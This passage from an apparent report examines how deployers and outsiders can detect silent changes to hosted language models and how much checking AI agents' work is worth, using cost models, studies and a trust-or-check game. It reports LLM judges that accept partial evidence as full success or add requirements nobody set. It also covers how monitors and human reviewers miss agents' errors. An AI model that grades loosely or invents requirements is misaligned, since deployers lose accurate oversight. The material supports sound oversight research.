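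In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of additional training. Checking one endpoint every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing and $332 for a set of 100 algebra questions.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints at ten companies for more than four months, comparing each 24-hour window with the previous one. To avoid thousands of false alarms from so many comparisons, they flagged a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

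This strict rule still flagged 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years (monitoring time summed over all endpoints), or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no detected changes in 6.9 endpoint-years. All but three of the suspected changes affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to stay the same.

Nobody has confirmed these changes. When Chauvin and colleagues contacted some of the companies, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The 37 cases are therefore evidence that outputs shifted, but they don't prove that the companies made undisclosed updates.

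The bigger practical problem is that only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoided the need for log-probabilities in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* by looking for border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable next token.

A model gives each token a score, and at temperature T the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is e^(d/T), where d is the difference between their scores. If the scores are tied, the ratio is 1 at any temperature. If a small change in the weights moves the scores apart by 0.01, the ratio at temperature 1 is about 1.01, which is very hard to notice. At temperature 0.001, the ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a service that used to give each of two answers about half the time will now give the same one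 almost every time.

Border inputs are easy to find. The tester sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get different answers. A near-tie is enough, because the rounding errors that make a model's answers vary at temperature zero can tip it either way. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints. If a host made its calculations fully repeatable, the tester would probably find no border inputs at temperature zero, but customers could then compare the host's answers directly.

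The tester samples each border input 50 times to establish a baseline. Each later check sends five border inputs three times each and measures how far the mix of answers has moved. In laboratory tests, this was almost as accurate as log-probability tracking. The four methods compare as follows, with annual costs for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices:

| Method | Access needed | Requests to the service | Reported cost |
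|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text output and a set of reference answers | About 250 per test | Under $1 per audit |
| Rank-based test | Text output and the model's weights | 100 per test | None reported |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities from the service | One per hour | $0.14 a year |
| Border inputs | Text output at temperature zero | 15 per check, after an initial search | $2.20 a year |

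In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes on eight. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate in the log-probability study, but the trial was short and used a different threshold. One detection matched a change disclosed in Together AI's public changelog, where the company had redirected the name of an older Mistral model to a different model. A customer who hadn't read the changelog would have been using the new model under the old name.

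### Does the change matter?

A detected change isn't necessarily a decline in quality. In the 2024 audit, the measured distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their programming scores differed. One of the 37 changes found through log-probabilities was probably a superficial change in how the host turned tokens into text. A change can even be an improvement. When vLLM's engineer repaired the template for Kimi K2, any of these tests might have flagged the repair even though customers would have been better off.

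Tests can also miss serious faults. The bug that made Claude Code forget its earlier reasoning was in the harness, so tests of the underlying model would not have found it. When Anthropic's servers misrouted 0.8% of requests in August 2025, a test that sent one request an hour would have encountered the fault about once every five days.

Ordinary benchmarks can't show whether a detected change affects refunds. Cai and colleagues found that a large Llama model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% at eight bits. A model could still have a problem with malformed tool calls even if its average score barely changes, so the hotel chain has to rerun its own refund tests after an alarm.

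Outsiders have no reference weights for closed models. The retailer can compare a closed model's answers with its earlier answers or with answers from the same model at another host, but neither comparison shows that the model is the one the developer evaluated. If the developer changed the model before the retailer collected its first answers, the baseline already includes that change.

### What attested hardware can prove

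Hardware can provide direct evidence of what a server is running. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor that protects programs and data from interference, even by the server's owner. It can also issue an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the software and weights it has loaded. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs support this.

Host B would need suitable hardware and would have to offer attestations to its customers. Someone would also have to publish hashes of the approved weights and software. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The hotel chain could then compare the attested hashes with the published ones. Cai and colleagues add that the serving software should be open source, since a matching hash is of little use if nobody can inspect the program. Even then, customers have to trust the hardware's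 manufacturer instead of the host.

The researchers measured the overhead on one GPU running a Llama model with eight billion parameters. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by about 3%, and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, throughput fell by 15%. A busy host would probably care most about the 3% figure, but these measurements date from 2025 and don't cover a large model spread over many GPUs.

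Mathematical proofs of correct computation could remove the need to trust the hardware, but they are much slower. Chauvin and colleagues cite a system that takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters.

Attestation can show which weights and software a host is running, but not whether they work well. If host B ran vLLM with the faulty Kimi template, its hardware could correctly attest to the right weights and the published software, and the tool calls would still fail. The developer would have to publish hashes of the complete setup it evaluated, including the template and settings, before an attestation could show that a host was serving that same setup.

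### Can outsiders link a service to its evaluation?

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined how much of this chain exists in practice. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, rates nine companies that sell access to their own models. It has 29 questions about matters such as version names, changelogs and safety evaluations. The average was 16.4 of 37 points, or 44%, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The individual answers are more informative than the totals:

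| What the researchers found | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| Published quantitative safety results | 7 |
| Documentation of how to request a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| A public list of the snapshots to which general names point | 2 |
| An evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way to link a response to its evaluation and verify the link | 0 |
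| Terms that neither restrict nor may discourage outside testing | 3 |

Most of these companies publish substantial evaluations, but outsiders can't verify that the results apply to the system in use. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report doesn't specify which snapshot produced the results.

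Anthropic came closest, stating in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, although some dangerous-capability figures are the highest across several internal versions. Customers still have only Anthropic's word that the model answering their requests is that snapshot.

The researchers also assessed seven hosts. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision of each model, which suggests that the others could too. Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps older versions available, so a tester can use the hash to return to the same version later. This is the strongest identifier in the sample, but without attestation the tester must still trust Replicate to run the version that the hash describes.

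Six of the nine companies have terms that restrict or may discourage outside testing. Cohere prohibits benchmarking, even though it had the highest percentage on the scorecard once the researchers excluded questions that didn't apply to it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products. These clauses probably wouldn't stop the hotel chain from testing its own refund agent, but they could deter a rival developer or a company that sells evaluations. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and the press reported that benchmarking was among its concerns.

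One person scored all the companies. The co-author then audited whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the companies independently, so there is no measure of how often two raters would agree. The scorecard also measures only public disclosure. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of a practice, but the company may have thorough internal records.

### Which changes should companies disclose?

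Rules on AI often require companies to report "material" or "substantial" changes without defining them. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts move beyond a set threshold | Update the documentation |
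| Component | A change to the system prompt, safety classifiers, routing, tools or similar parts | Log the change publicly within a fixed period |

The researchers' numerical thresholds are only illustrations. Choosing thresholds for actual use would be difficult, because a company could keep its system's answers to the fixed prompts stable while other answers changed. The researchers suggest rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders use secret prompts, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

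The component trigger would be the easiest to apply, since a company knows when it edits its own system. It would also have been useful in August 2025, when a public log of Anthropic's load-balancing change could have helped customers connect the change to that day's spike in complaints. But a host that adjusts its servers every day would produce a long log, and the one harmful change might be hard to find in it.

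Abraham and Bucknall also want legal protection for people who test services in good faith. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, notify the company and have no commercial purpose. Academics and public auditors would meet the last condition, but it could exclude the hotel chain, which has the strongest reason to test host B.

### Testing an update before adopting it

Deployers can act without waiting for better disclosure. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that deployers test each new model version before using it, as they would any other software update. The deployer first writes a production contract, a list of measurable requirements for its application. The airline's contract might require a valid amount in every refund call, no payment without an identity check, and the correct fare rule in at least 95% of cases.

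The deployer then builds a regression suite, a set of tests it reruns to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. Each type of risk gets its own group of tests, because an overall average can hide a serious decline. Suppose the airline tests 900 ordinary refunds and 100 two-card refunds. If a new model raises accuracy on the ordinary refunds from 97% to 99% but lowers it on the two-card refunds from 95% to 80%, the overall score still rises from 96.8% to 97.1%. A compatibility gate blocks the update if any group misses its threshold, and someone has to review the failure before the airline can switch.

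The gate works only if the airline controls when it switches to a new model version. If it requests the model by its "latest" name, a new version will already be handling refunds by the time the tests run. The airline would have to request a dated snapshot, test the next snapshot alongside the current one, and then change the name in its settings. Even then, the software around the snapshot can change.

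The evidence for this framework is thin. Chishti and colleagues tried 25 prompts by hand on seven Claude models, with three to five runs each, through Anthropic's chat website. Results differed most between models on tasks that required a strict output format. Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote a database function that passed every test on one day and failed one the next. The researchers suggest that an undisclosed infrastructure change could be the cause, but with so few runs, ordinary variation is at least as plausible.

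They also cite a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June, and they say this happened without a new version. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study explicitly compared different versions. The drop is therefore a good reason to test new versions, but it isn't evidence of a silent update.

The researchers set the trial's thresholds by intuition and list calibration among the unsolved problems. Suppose the airline runs 20 tests in each group and requires at least 19 successes. An agent that succeeds 97% of the time would miss that threshold about 12% of the time even if nothing had changed. With three such groups, the gate would block about 32% of harmless updates. More tests per group would reduce false alarms, but each test costs money and someone has to keep the expected answers up to date.

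The airline could save some of that money by using border inputs to decide when to run the full suite. It would still run the suite after every announced update. Between updates, it would run the suite after an alarm. It would also run it occasionally at random, since some faults change how the agent handles refunds without changing its responses to the border inputs.

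## What checking costs and how much of it pays

The airline's costs for testing an update include model fees, paying someone to read the results and, for disputed cases, hiring an expert on fare rules. The airline also can't release the update until the tests finish. Some evidence can't simply be bought, since neither the hotel chain nor an auditor can inspect host B's server logs without host B's permission. Deployers therefore have to decide how many checks to pay for and which cases to check.

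### Fees, time and expertise

Model fees are the easiest cost to look up. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) takes them from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents that tracks costs. The median run through τ-bench's 50 airline tasks cost $22, or $0.44 per task, though the most expensive agent cost $3.61 per task. At the median price, the 2,995 simulated refunds needed to rule out a failure rate above 0.1% would cost the retailer about $1,300. Having a clerk check every result at $5 each would add almost $15,000.

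Longer tasks cost more to check. Shi, Sun and colleagues report in *EarlyEval* (2026) that one pass through the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost $760 with GPT-5.5 and $935 with Gemini 3.1 Pro in June 2026. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of running nine models once through the leaderboard's nine benchmarks at about $40,000. Running each task eight times, the minimum for estimating pass^8, would cost about $320,000.

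Both research teams found ways to save money, but neither method suits the retailer. Ndzomga keeps only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, which removes 44% to 70% of the tasks and still ranks agents in nearly the same order. The smaller set doesn't predict agents' scores well, though, and it would leave out most routine refunds because nearly every agent gets them right. Shi and colleagues stop a run once its outcome looks predictable, which saves 13% to 26% of the steps but shifts an agent's measured success rate by one or two percentage points on average. That error hardly matters when choosing between agents that solve 60% and 75% of tasks, but it is about as large as the failure rate of an agent that fails on 2% of refunds.

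Most deployers rely on people to judge the results. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation. People's time doesn't become cheaper when models do, and it can run short. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company wanted to use AI to double the number of code changes per engineer, and by the end it had roughly done so. Total changes were 3.1 times the early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each handled about twice as many changes.

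The company coped mainly by shifting review from people to software. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, while software reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The share of changes with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than comparable changes by the same authors.

The share of changes the company later reversed didn't rise, which may mean that the reviews it gave up had caught little. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and outages. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies may see a smaller surge in work to review.

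Expert time is even scarcer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives the cost of verifying a task as w × t / S, where w is the checker's wage, t is the time until the outcome becomes clear and S is the checker's experience. A fare expert with twice a clerk's experience would halve the cost at the same wage, but would raise it by half at three times the wage. Slow outcomes are expensive to verify because the checker remains responsible until the outcome is clear. A wrong refund appears in the payment records the same day, whereas a bad investment may take years to show. The paper assumes this formula rather than estimating it from data, but the formula explains why cheaper AI models don't automatically make checking cheaper.

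### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a clerk costs the retailer $30 an hour and needs ten minutes to check a refund before the money goes out, so each check costs $5. The agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, each mistake loses $200, and the clerk catches 90% of mistakes. A check pays for itself if

failure probability × loss × detection rate > cost of the check.

The left side is 0.02 × $200 × 0.9 = $3.60, so checking every refund would lose the retailer $1.40 per check. Checking would pay if the failure rate rose above 5 / (200 × 0.9), or about 2.8%, or if each mistake cost more than about $278. The second threshold matters because a wrong refund can also lose the retailer a customer, and the retailer may forget to count that loss.

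The retailer can do better if it knows which refunds are risky. Suppose the agent's confidence scores separate out a fifth of refunds with a failure rate of 8%, leaving the rest with 0.5%. The average is still 2%. A check in the risky fifth is worth 0.08 × $200 × 0.9 = $14.40, nearly three times its cost, while a check on any other refund is worth only $0.90. For 1,000 refunds, the options compare as follows:

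| Policy | Cost of checks | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Check every refund | $5,000 | $400 | $5,400 |
| Check a random fifth | $1,000 | $3,280 | $4,280 |
| Check the riskiest fifth | $1,000 | $1,120 | $2,120 |

All of the gain comes from discrimination, the agent's ability to give its mistakes lower confidence than its successes. If the confidence scores carried no information, the "riskiest" fifth would be a random fifth, and checking it would cost more than not checking. The scores of the most accurate agent on Princeton's dashboard carry almost no information.

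*READY or Not* measures the same effect in clinical audits. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Claude Sonnet 5's. At $5 per review, the difference would be $480 per 1,000 cases, and a review by a clinician would cost far more than $5.

The rule also depends on knowing the failure rate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewing another model's drafts. Under the instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so full checking saved time once the error rate exceeded 4.5%. In almost every review, the model checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near that rate. When the researchers told it that the error rate was 3% although it was 30%, it made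 about seven fewer lookups per draft. The experiment did not test people, but a retailer that relied on last year's failure rate could make the same mistake.

### Random and risk-weighted samples

Random checks keep the estimate of the failure rate up to date. If the retailer checks 50 random refunds a day, it loses 50 × $1.40, or $70, a day by the private rule. A month of checks measures the failure rate to within about 0.7 percentage points, enough to distinguish 2% from 4% and so to tell whether checking every refund has become worthwhile. Random samples are poor at finding rare faults. A fault that affects one refund in 10,000 has only a 14% chance of turning up among the month's 1,500 checks.

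Risk-weighted sampling gives a refund a higher chance of review if it is more likely to be wrong or if a mistake would cost more. Even in the low-risk group, a check on a $2,000 refund is worth 0.005 × $2,000 × 0.9 = $9. This method fails when the risk score is wrong. If the agent assigns high confidence to two-card refunds but gets them all wrong, a clerk who reviews only low-confidence cases will never see those errors.

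The retailer can protect itself by also checking, say, one in 50 of the refunds that look safe. When it estimates the overall failure rate, it has to count each of those checks 50 times, or the estimate will be almost four times the true rate.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated errors in SNAP, the US food-aid programme, and found that more jurisdictions reached their target when they combined ordinary review with review of AI-flagged cases than when they reviewed flagged cases alone. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 25 jurisdictions reached their target with the combination and 17 with flags alone. When it flagged all the errors it could detect, the combination still did better, by 27 to 21, because the AI could not detect some types of error.

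### Using another model as the judge

An automated judge, a model that grades another model's work, can be cheap enough to check everything. Suppose one costs $0.10 per refund and sends the clerk 70% of wrong refunds and 5% of correct ones. For 1,000 refunds, the clerk would check 14 wrong and 49 correct ones, and the total cost, including remaining losses, would be about $1,895, compared with $2,120 for checking the riskiest fifth. If the judge flagged only 60% of wrong refunds, the total would rise to $2,245, and the retailer would do better to use the agent's confidence scores.

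Good judges can be expensive. In PaperBench, where agents replicate machine-learning papers, Hugging Face puts the cost of grading one paper at $66 with OpenAI's o3-mini and about $830 with the larger o1.

Judges also make characteristic mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared judges' reasons with those of human graders and found that the judges accept partial evidence as proof of full success or add requirements that nobody set. A judge grading the refund agent might take a promise to refund as proof of payment, or fail a correct refund because the agent didn't apologise.

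The 70% in the example has to apply to the mistakes this agent makes. A judge may do well on a general test and still miss most of the agent's errors if it gets the same things wrong. If both misread the airline's rule on missed connections, the agent will issue the wrong refund and the judge will approve it. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calculates that a person who catches 80% of hazards and an AI that catches 60% together miss 8% (0.2 × 0.4). This assumes their errors are independent. If the AI also missed everything the person missed, together they would miss 20%, the same as the person alone.

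Researchers have measured how far models' errors overlap, with mixed results:

| Source | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Ten judges | Average correlation between errors of 0.21 |
| *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), citing earlier work | Pairs of models that both got a question wrong | Same wrong answer about 60% of the time |
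| *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) | Judges from two model families, Qwen and Gemma | Same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims both got wrong |
| *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* | Three leading models from different companies | Errors overlapped by 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding |

The design effect from clustered trials also applies to judges with a correlation of 0.21. Ten such judges provide as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones, and adding more judges would never raise that number above five. Hossain and colleagues found that ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better than another in up to 28% of comparisons where the evidence didn't support it.

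Buying the judge from a different company doesn't reliably prevent shared errors. In the fact-checking study, the large Qwen model's errors were more like Gemma's than a smaller Qwen model's. The 16% and 21% overlaps are more encouraging and come from tasks closer to agents' work, but they still reflect some correlation. Two independent judges that were each wrong on a fifth of cases would share about 11% of their combined errors. The retailer can test a judge on its own agent by having clerks label a few hundred refunds and counting how many of the wrong ones the judge flags.

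Combining different judges helps with some errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems combined caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. He didn't measure false alarms, so the pooled reviews may also have contained many mistaken criticisms.

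*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that missing steps in an argument were the hardest errors for both people and models to notice. If a model judge overlooks a skipped identity check, a clerk may therefore miss it too. A few lines of code that search the tool log for the check would catch the omission every time.

### How well people catch agents' mistakes

The clerk's 90% detection rate is probably optimistic. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an agent to write the code. Two of the six solutions were correct, two had defects that made the visible tests fail, and two had silent defects that the tests missed. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they caught 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%.

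At that detection rate, checking every refund would return only $1.56 per $5 check. Checking the riskiest fifth would return $6.24 per check, which is still worthwhile but only $1.24 more than the check costs.

In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so their confidence was of little use as a warning. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though some of the extra time may have gone into fixing it. Better programmers caught more defects, but people who often delegated work to agents did no better than others.

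A recent failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

The experiment can't show how people behave when mistakes are rare, because four of every six solutions were defective. The best evidence on rare mistakes comes from visual search. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers slipped breast scans into a radiology practice's normal workload, where about 1% of cases showed cancer. Radiologists missed more cancers there than in a laboratory session where cancers were common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear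 in 10% of images or fewer. Checking a refund differs from scanning an image because a clerk can follow a written list, but clerks could plausibly also miss a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are rare.

If it occurs, improving the agent reduces the value of checking in two ways. For example, if the failure rate falls from 2% to 0.5% and the clerk's detection rate falls from 90% to 60% as a result, a check is worth $0.60 instead of $3.60. Selective review counteracts this because the clerk finds a mistake in roughly one of every 12 refunds reviewed instead of one in 50.

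The retailer could also plant wrong refunds among the real ones, which would keep mistakes frequent and show how often the clerk catches them. An earlier experiment on visual search tested seven ways to improve detection of rare targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, though they also increased false alarms. Having two people search together didn't help.

Better displays may not solve the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. Still, if the clerk needed five minutes instead of ten and caught as many mistakes, a check would cost $2.50, and checking every refund in the original example would save more than it cost.

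### What the private rule leaves out

A deployer that follows the private rule counts only its own losses. Catalini and colleagues treat this as the central market failure in their model. Each task has a verification budget, the most that anyone will pay to check it. When checking costs more than that, firms still deploy the agent if it is cheaper than a person, and some of the harm from its mistakes falls on others. The model goes too far in treating unverified work as if it produced nothing, since the retailer's unchecked agent still handles 98 of 100 refunds correctly. But the gap between private and shared benefit doesn't depend on that assumption.

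A small shop with 300 refunds a month would lose 300 × $1.40, or $420, by checking them all. Suppose the checks reveal a fault in the agent, the developer repairs it, and the repair saves every shop of this size $300 before the next model replaces this one. The shop won't pay $420 to save $300. As with the test of host B, each of 100 such shops would wait for another to pay, though one shop's checks would save them $30,000 in total.

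The same problem affects published evaluations. A Hugging Face article describes how a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run much the same test because none of them publishes detailed results that the others could use. The article promotes a shared format for such results, from a project its authors run. They estimate that using each expensive result twice would save more money than all the methods for shortening tests. The group that pays for the first run would get little of that saving.

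Checks can also prevent mistakes that nobody would have caught. If the developer expects some customers to check refunds and leave when they find too many errors, it has a reason to test each update more carefully. A retailer that checks nothing also gets the better agent, and the $3.60 that a check is worth to the retailer doing it doesn't include that benefit.

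## How the cost of checking shapes what developers supply

If too few customers check their refunds, a developer may earn more by skipping careful tests of its updates. *Trust or Check?* works out that threshold by modeling users and developers as players in a repeated game.

### The game

A developer in this game supplies either safe systems, which follow the rules and cost more to build, or unsafe ones, and never switches. A user is whoever decides whether to adopt a system and whether to check it, so in the refund example the users are the retailer, the airline and the hotel chain. A round could be a month of refunds. These quantities determine what each side earns:

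| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the paper's simulations |
|---|---|---|
| b | What a developer earns per round from a user who adopts its system | 4 |
| c | The extra cost per round of supplying a safe system | 0.5 |
| v | The penalty per round for an unsafe system that a user has adopted | 0.1 to 1 |
| B | The user's benefit per round from a safe system | 4 |
| μ | The fraction of B that an unsafe system delivers, negative if it does harm | Usually −0.2 |
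| ε | The user's cost for one check | 0 to 2 |
| r | The number of rounds | 10 |

A safe developer pays c even if nobody adopts its system. The penalty stands for fines or damages, and no regulator is a player in the game.

Users can follow five strategies, which give them these average payoffs per round:

| User | Behaviour | With a safe developer | With an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-checker | Adopts in every round and never checks | B | μB |
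| Non-adopter | Never adopts | 0 | 0 |
| Constant checker | Adopts at first, checks every round, and adopts again only after a safe result | B − ε | μB/r − ε |
| Truster | Starts as a constant checker, but after three safe results in a row checks only 25% of the time | B − sε | μB/r − ε |
| Distruster | Starts as a constant checker, but after three unsafe results in a row stays away and checks only 25% of the time | B − ε | μB/r − sε |

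Here s is the share of rounds in which a user checks, if they check the first three rounds and, on average, a quarter of the rest. With ten rounds, s is 0.475. A constant checker who meets an unsafe developer adopts once, sees the problem and stops adopting. They still check every round to see whether the developer has improved, whereas a distruster skips most of those checks.

### When safety pays the developer

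Suppose every user adopts in the first round, a share x never checks, and the rest follow any of the three checking strategies. A safe developer earns b − c per round from each user. An unsafe developer earns b − v per round from never-checkers. It earns the same from checking users in the first round and nothing afterwards, which averages (b − v)/r per round. The developer's gain from safety is the difference:

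(b − c) − x(b − v) − (1 − x)(b − v)/r.

When b = 4, c = 1, v = 0.5 and r = 10, the gain is 3 − 3.5x − 0.35(1 − x), or 2.65 − 3.15x, which is positive until x passes about 84%. If one user in six checks, developers do better by supplying safe systems, and the other five users get those systems without checking.

Setting the gain to zero gives the general threshold, x = [r(b − c) − (b − v)] / [(r − 1)(b − v)]. Changing one value at a time moves it as follows:

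| Change to the example | Share of never-checkers above which safety stops paying |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| Safety costs 2 instead of 1 | 52% |
| Safety costs 3 | 21% |
| No penalty | 72% |
| Penalty of 0.9 instead of 0.5 | 96% |
| 2 rounds instead of 10 | 71% |
| 100 rounds | 86% |

The cost of safety matters most here. Longer relationships help a little, because an unsafe developer loses more future income when a checking user leaves. The commentary in *Trust or Check?* implies that longer relationships require larger penalties, but the paper's formulas imply smaller ones.

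If the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, the developer gains v − c by supplying safe systems even when no users check (x = 100%).

Users who don't adopt weaken the incentive to be safe, because a safe developer bears the cost of safety but earns nothing from them. In the example, once about 73% of users refuse to adopt, safety becomes unprofitable even if all the others check. So when customers have lost confidence, a developer may not profit from trying to win it back.

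### Why users stop checking

Suppose all developers are safe and each check costs 0.40. A never-checker earns 4 per round, and a constant checker earns 4 − 0.40 = 3.60. A truster checks the first three rounds and, on average, 1.75 of the remaining seven. It makes 4.75 checks instead of ten, so checking costs it an average of 0.19 per round and it earns 3.81.

Trust cuts the cost of checking by more than half, but never checking costs even less. If users copy whoever earns most, checking declines when developers supply safe systems, because users who never check then earn more. Developers start to gain from supplying unsafe systems once the share of users who never check passes the developer's threshold, provided the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.

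Checking becomes worthwhile again when enough developers are unsafe. With checks at 0.40 and the paper's other values, the payoffs favour these strategies:

| Share of developers that are safe | Most profitable strategy |
|---|---|
| Below 7% | Never adopt |
| 7% to 50% | Distruster |
| 50% to 63% | Truster |
| Above 63% | Never check |

A user who cares only about its own payoff would therefore stop checking while more than a third of developers were still unsafe. The result depends on how much harm an unsafe system does. Here it lowers the user's payoff by 0.8 per round, only twice as much as a check does. If it lowered the payoff by 8, never checking would give the highest payoff only when more than about 97% of developers were safe.

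Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Trust, but verify?*, Goeschl and Jarke (2017) ran a laboratory game in which one player decides whether to trust another and may have to pay to find out whether the other player honoured that trust. An earlier version of the paper reports 152 participants. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* reports that people in this experiment checked less when they had to pay for it and less in later rounds. The decline in later rounds may not reflect trust, because the game had a fixed end and information about a partner is worth less when few rounds remain.

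Language models can also check a partner less when it is reliable. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) found that four of six models cut their paid checks of a reliable partner by roughly 60% to 85%. But in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026), six of the seven models tested often bought checks that weren't worth their cost. If deployers let models decide when to check, checking might therefore decline more slowly than it would if the models followed the payoffs.

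### Where the market settles

*Trust or Check?* finds three simple outcomes that can be stable, meaning that the players return to them after a small disturbance:

| Outcome | Condition for stability |
|---|---|
| Nobody adopts, and all systems are unsafe | Unsafe systems harm users (μ is negative) |
| Everyone adopts unsafe systems | Unsafe systems still benefit users (μ is positive), and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety |
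| Everyone adopts safe systems | The penalty is larger than the cost of safety |

Wide adoption of unsafe systems is probably the closest match for an unreliable refund agent. If an agent gets 4% of refunds wrong instead of 2%, the retailer may still save money by using it. The retailer would prefer the better agent but has no reason to give up the worse one, so the developer doesn't lose a customer. In further simulations with μ at 0.2, users widely adopted the systems whether or not trusters were present, and developers supplied safe systems only when penalties were strong.

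If unsafe systems do harm and the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, there are two stable outcomes, one in which nobody adopts and one in which everyone adopts safe systems. Which one the market reaches depends on where it starts. When all systems are unsafe, a user loses by adopting, and a developer that switches to safety pays for it without attracting customers. The paper concludes that trusters and distrusters don't change which outcomes are possible but strongly influence which one the market reaches. Affordable checks therefore have a role even where penalties are high.

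The stability conditions don't show how long the market takes to settle or how much chance matters, so the paper adds three kinds of analysis.

One analysis uses finite populations of 100 users and 100 developers. Each player compares its payoff with a random peer's and copies the peer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.1d)), where d is the peer's payoff advantage. If a constant checker's payoff is 0.40 below a never-checker's, it has only a 51% chance of copying the never-checker, so randomness strongly influences any single step. Including trusters and distrusters raised adoption at every checking cost analyzed. These two types were the most common users when a check cost less than about 0.2. At higher costs, most users either adopted without checking or didn't adopt, depending on the penalty.

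Replicator dynamics remove chance by treating the populations as infinitely large, and each strategy grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. These simulations set the penalty at 0.1 and the cost of safety at 0.5, so the penalty alone could not keep developers safe. When checks cost little, all developers became safe. At a checking cost of 0.5, safety and checking rose and fell in cycles. At a checking cost of 1, users stopped adopting and developers supplied unsafe systems.

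The paper links the cycles to a balance point that mixes never-checkers with non-adopters. That explanation doesn't fit because that balance point exists only if the penalty is at least as large as the cost of safety. A mixture of never-checkers and distrusters is a more plausible centre. The paper rules it out, but for a reason that holds only when unsafe systems benefit users, and in these simulations they harm them. With the simulation's values, the formula gives a balance of 89% never-checkers and 11% distrusters among users, with 49% of developers being safe.

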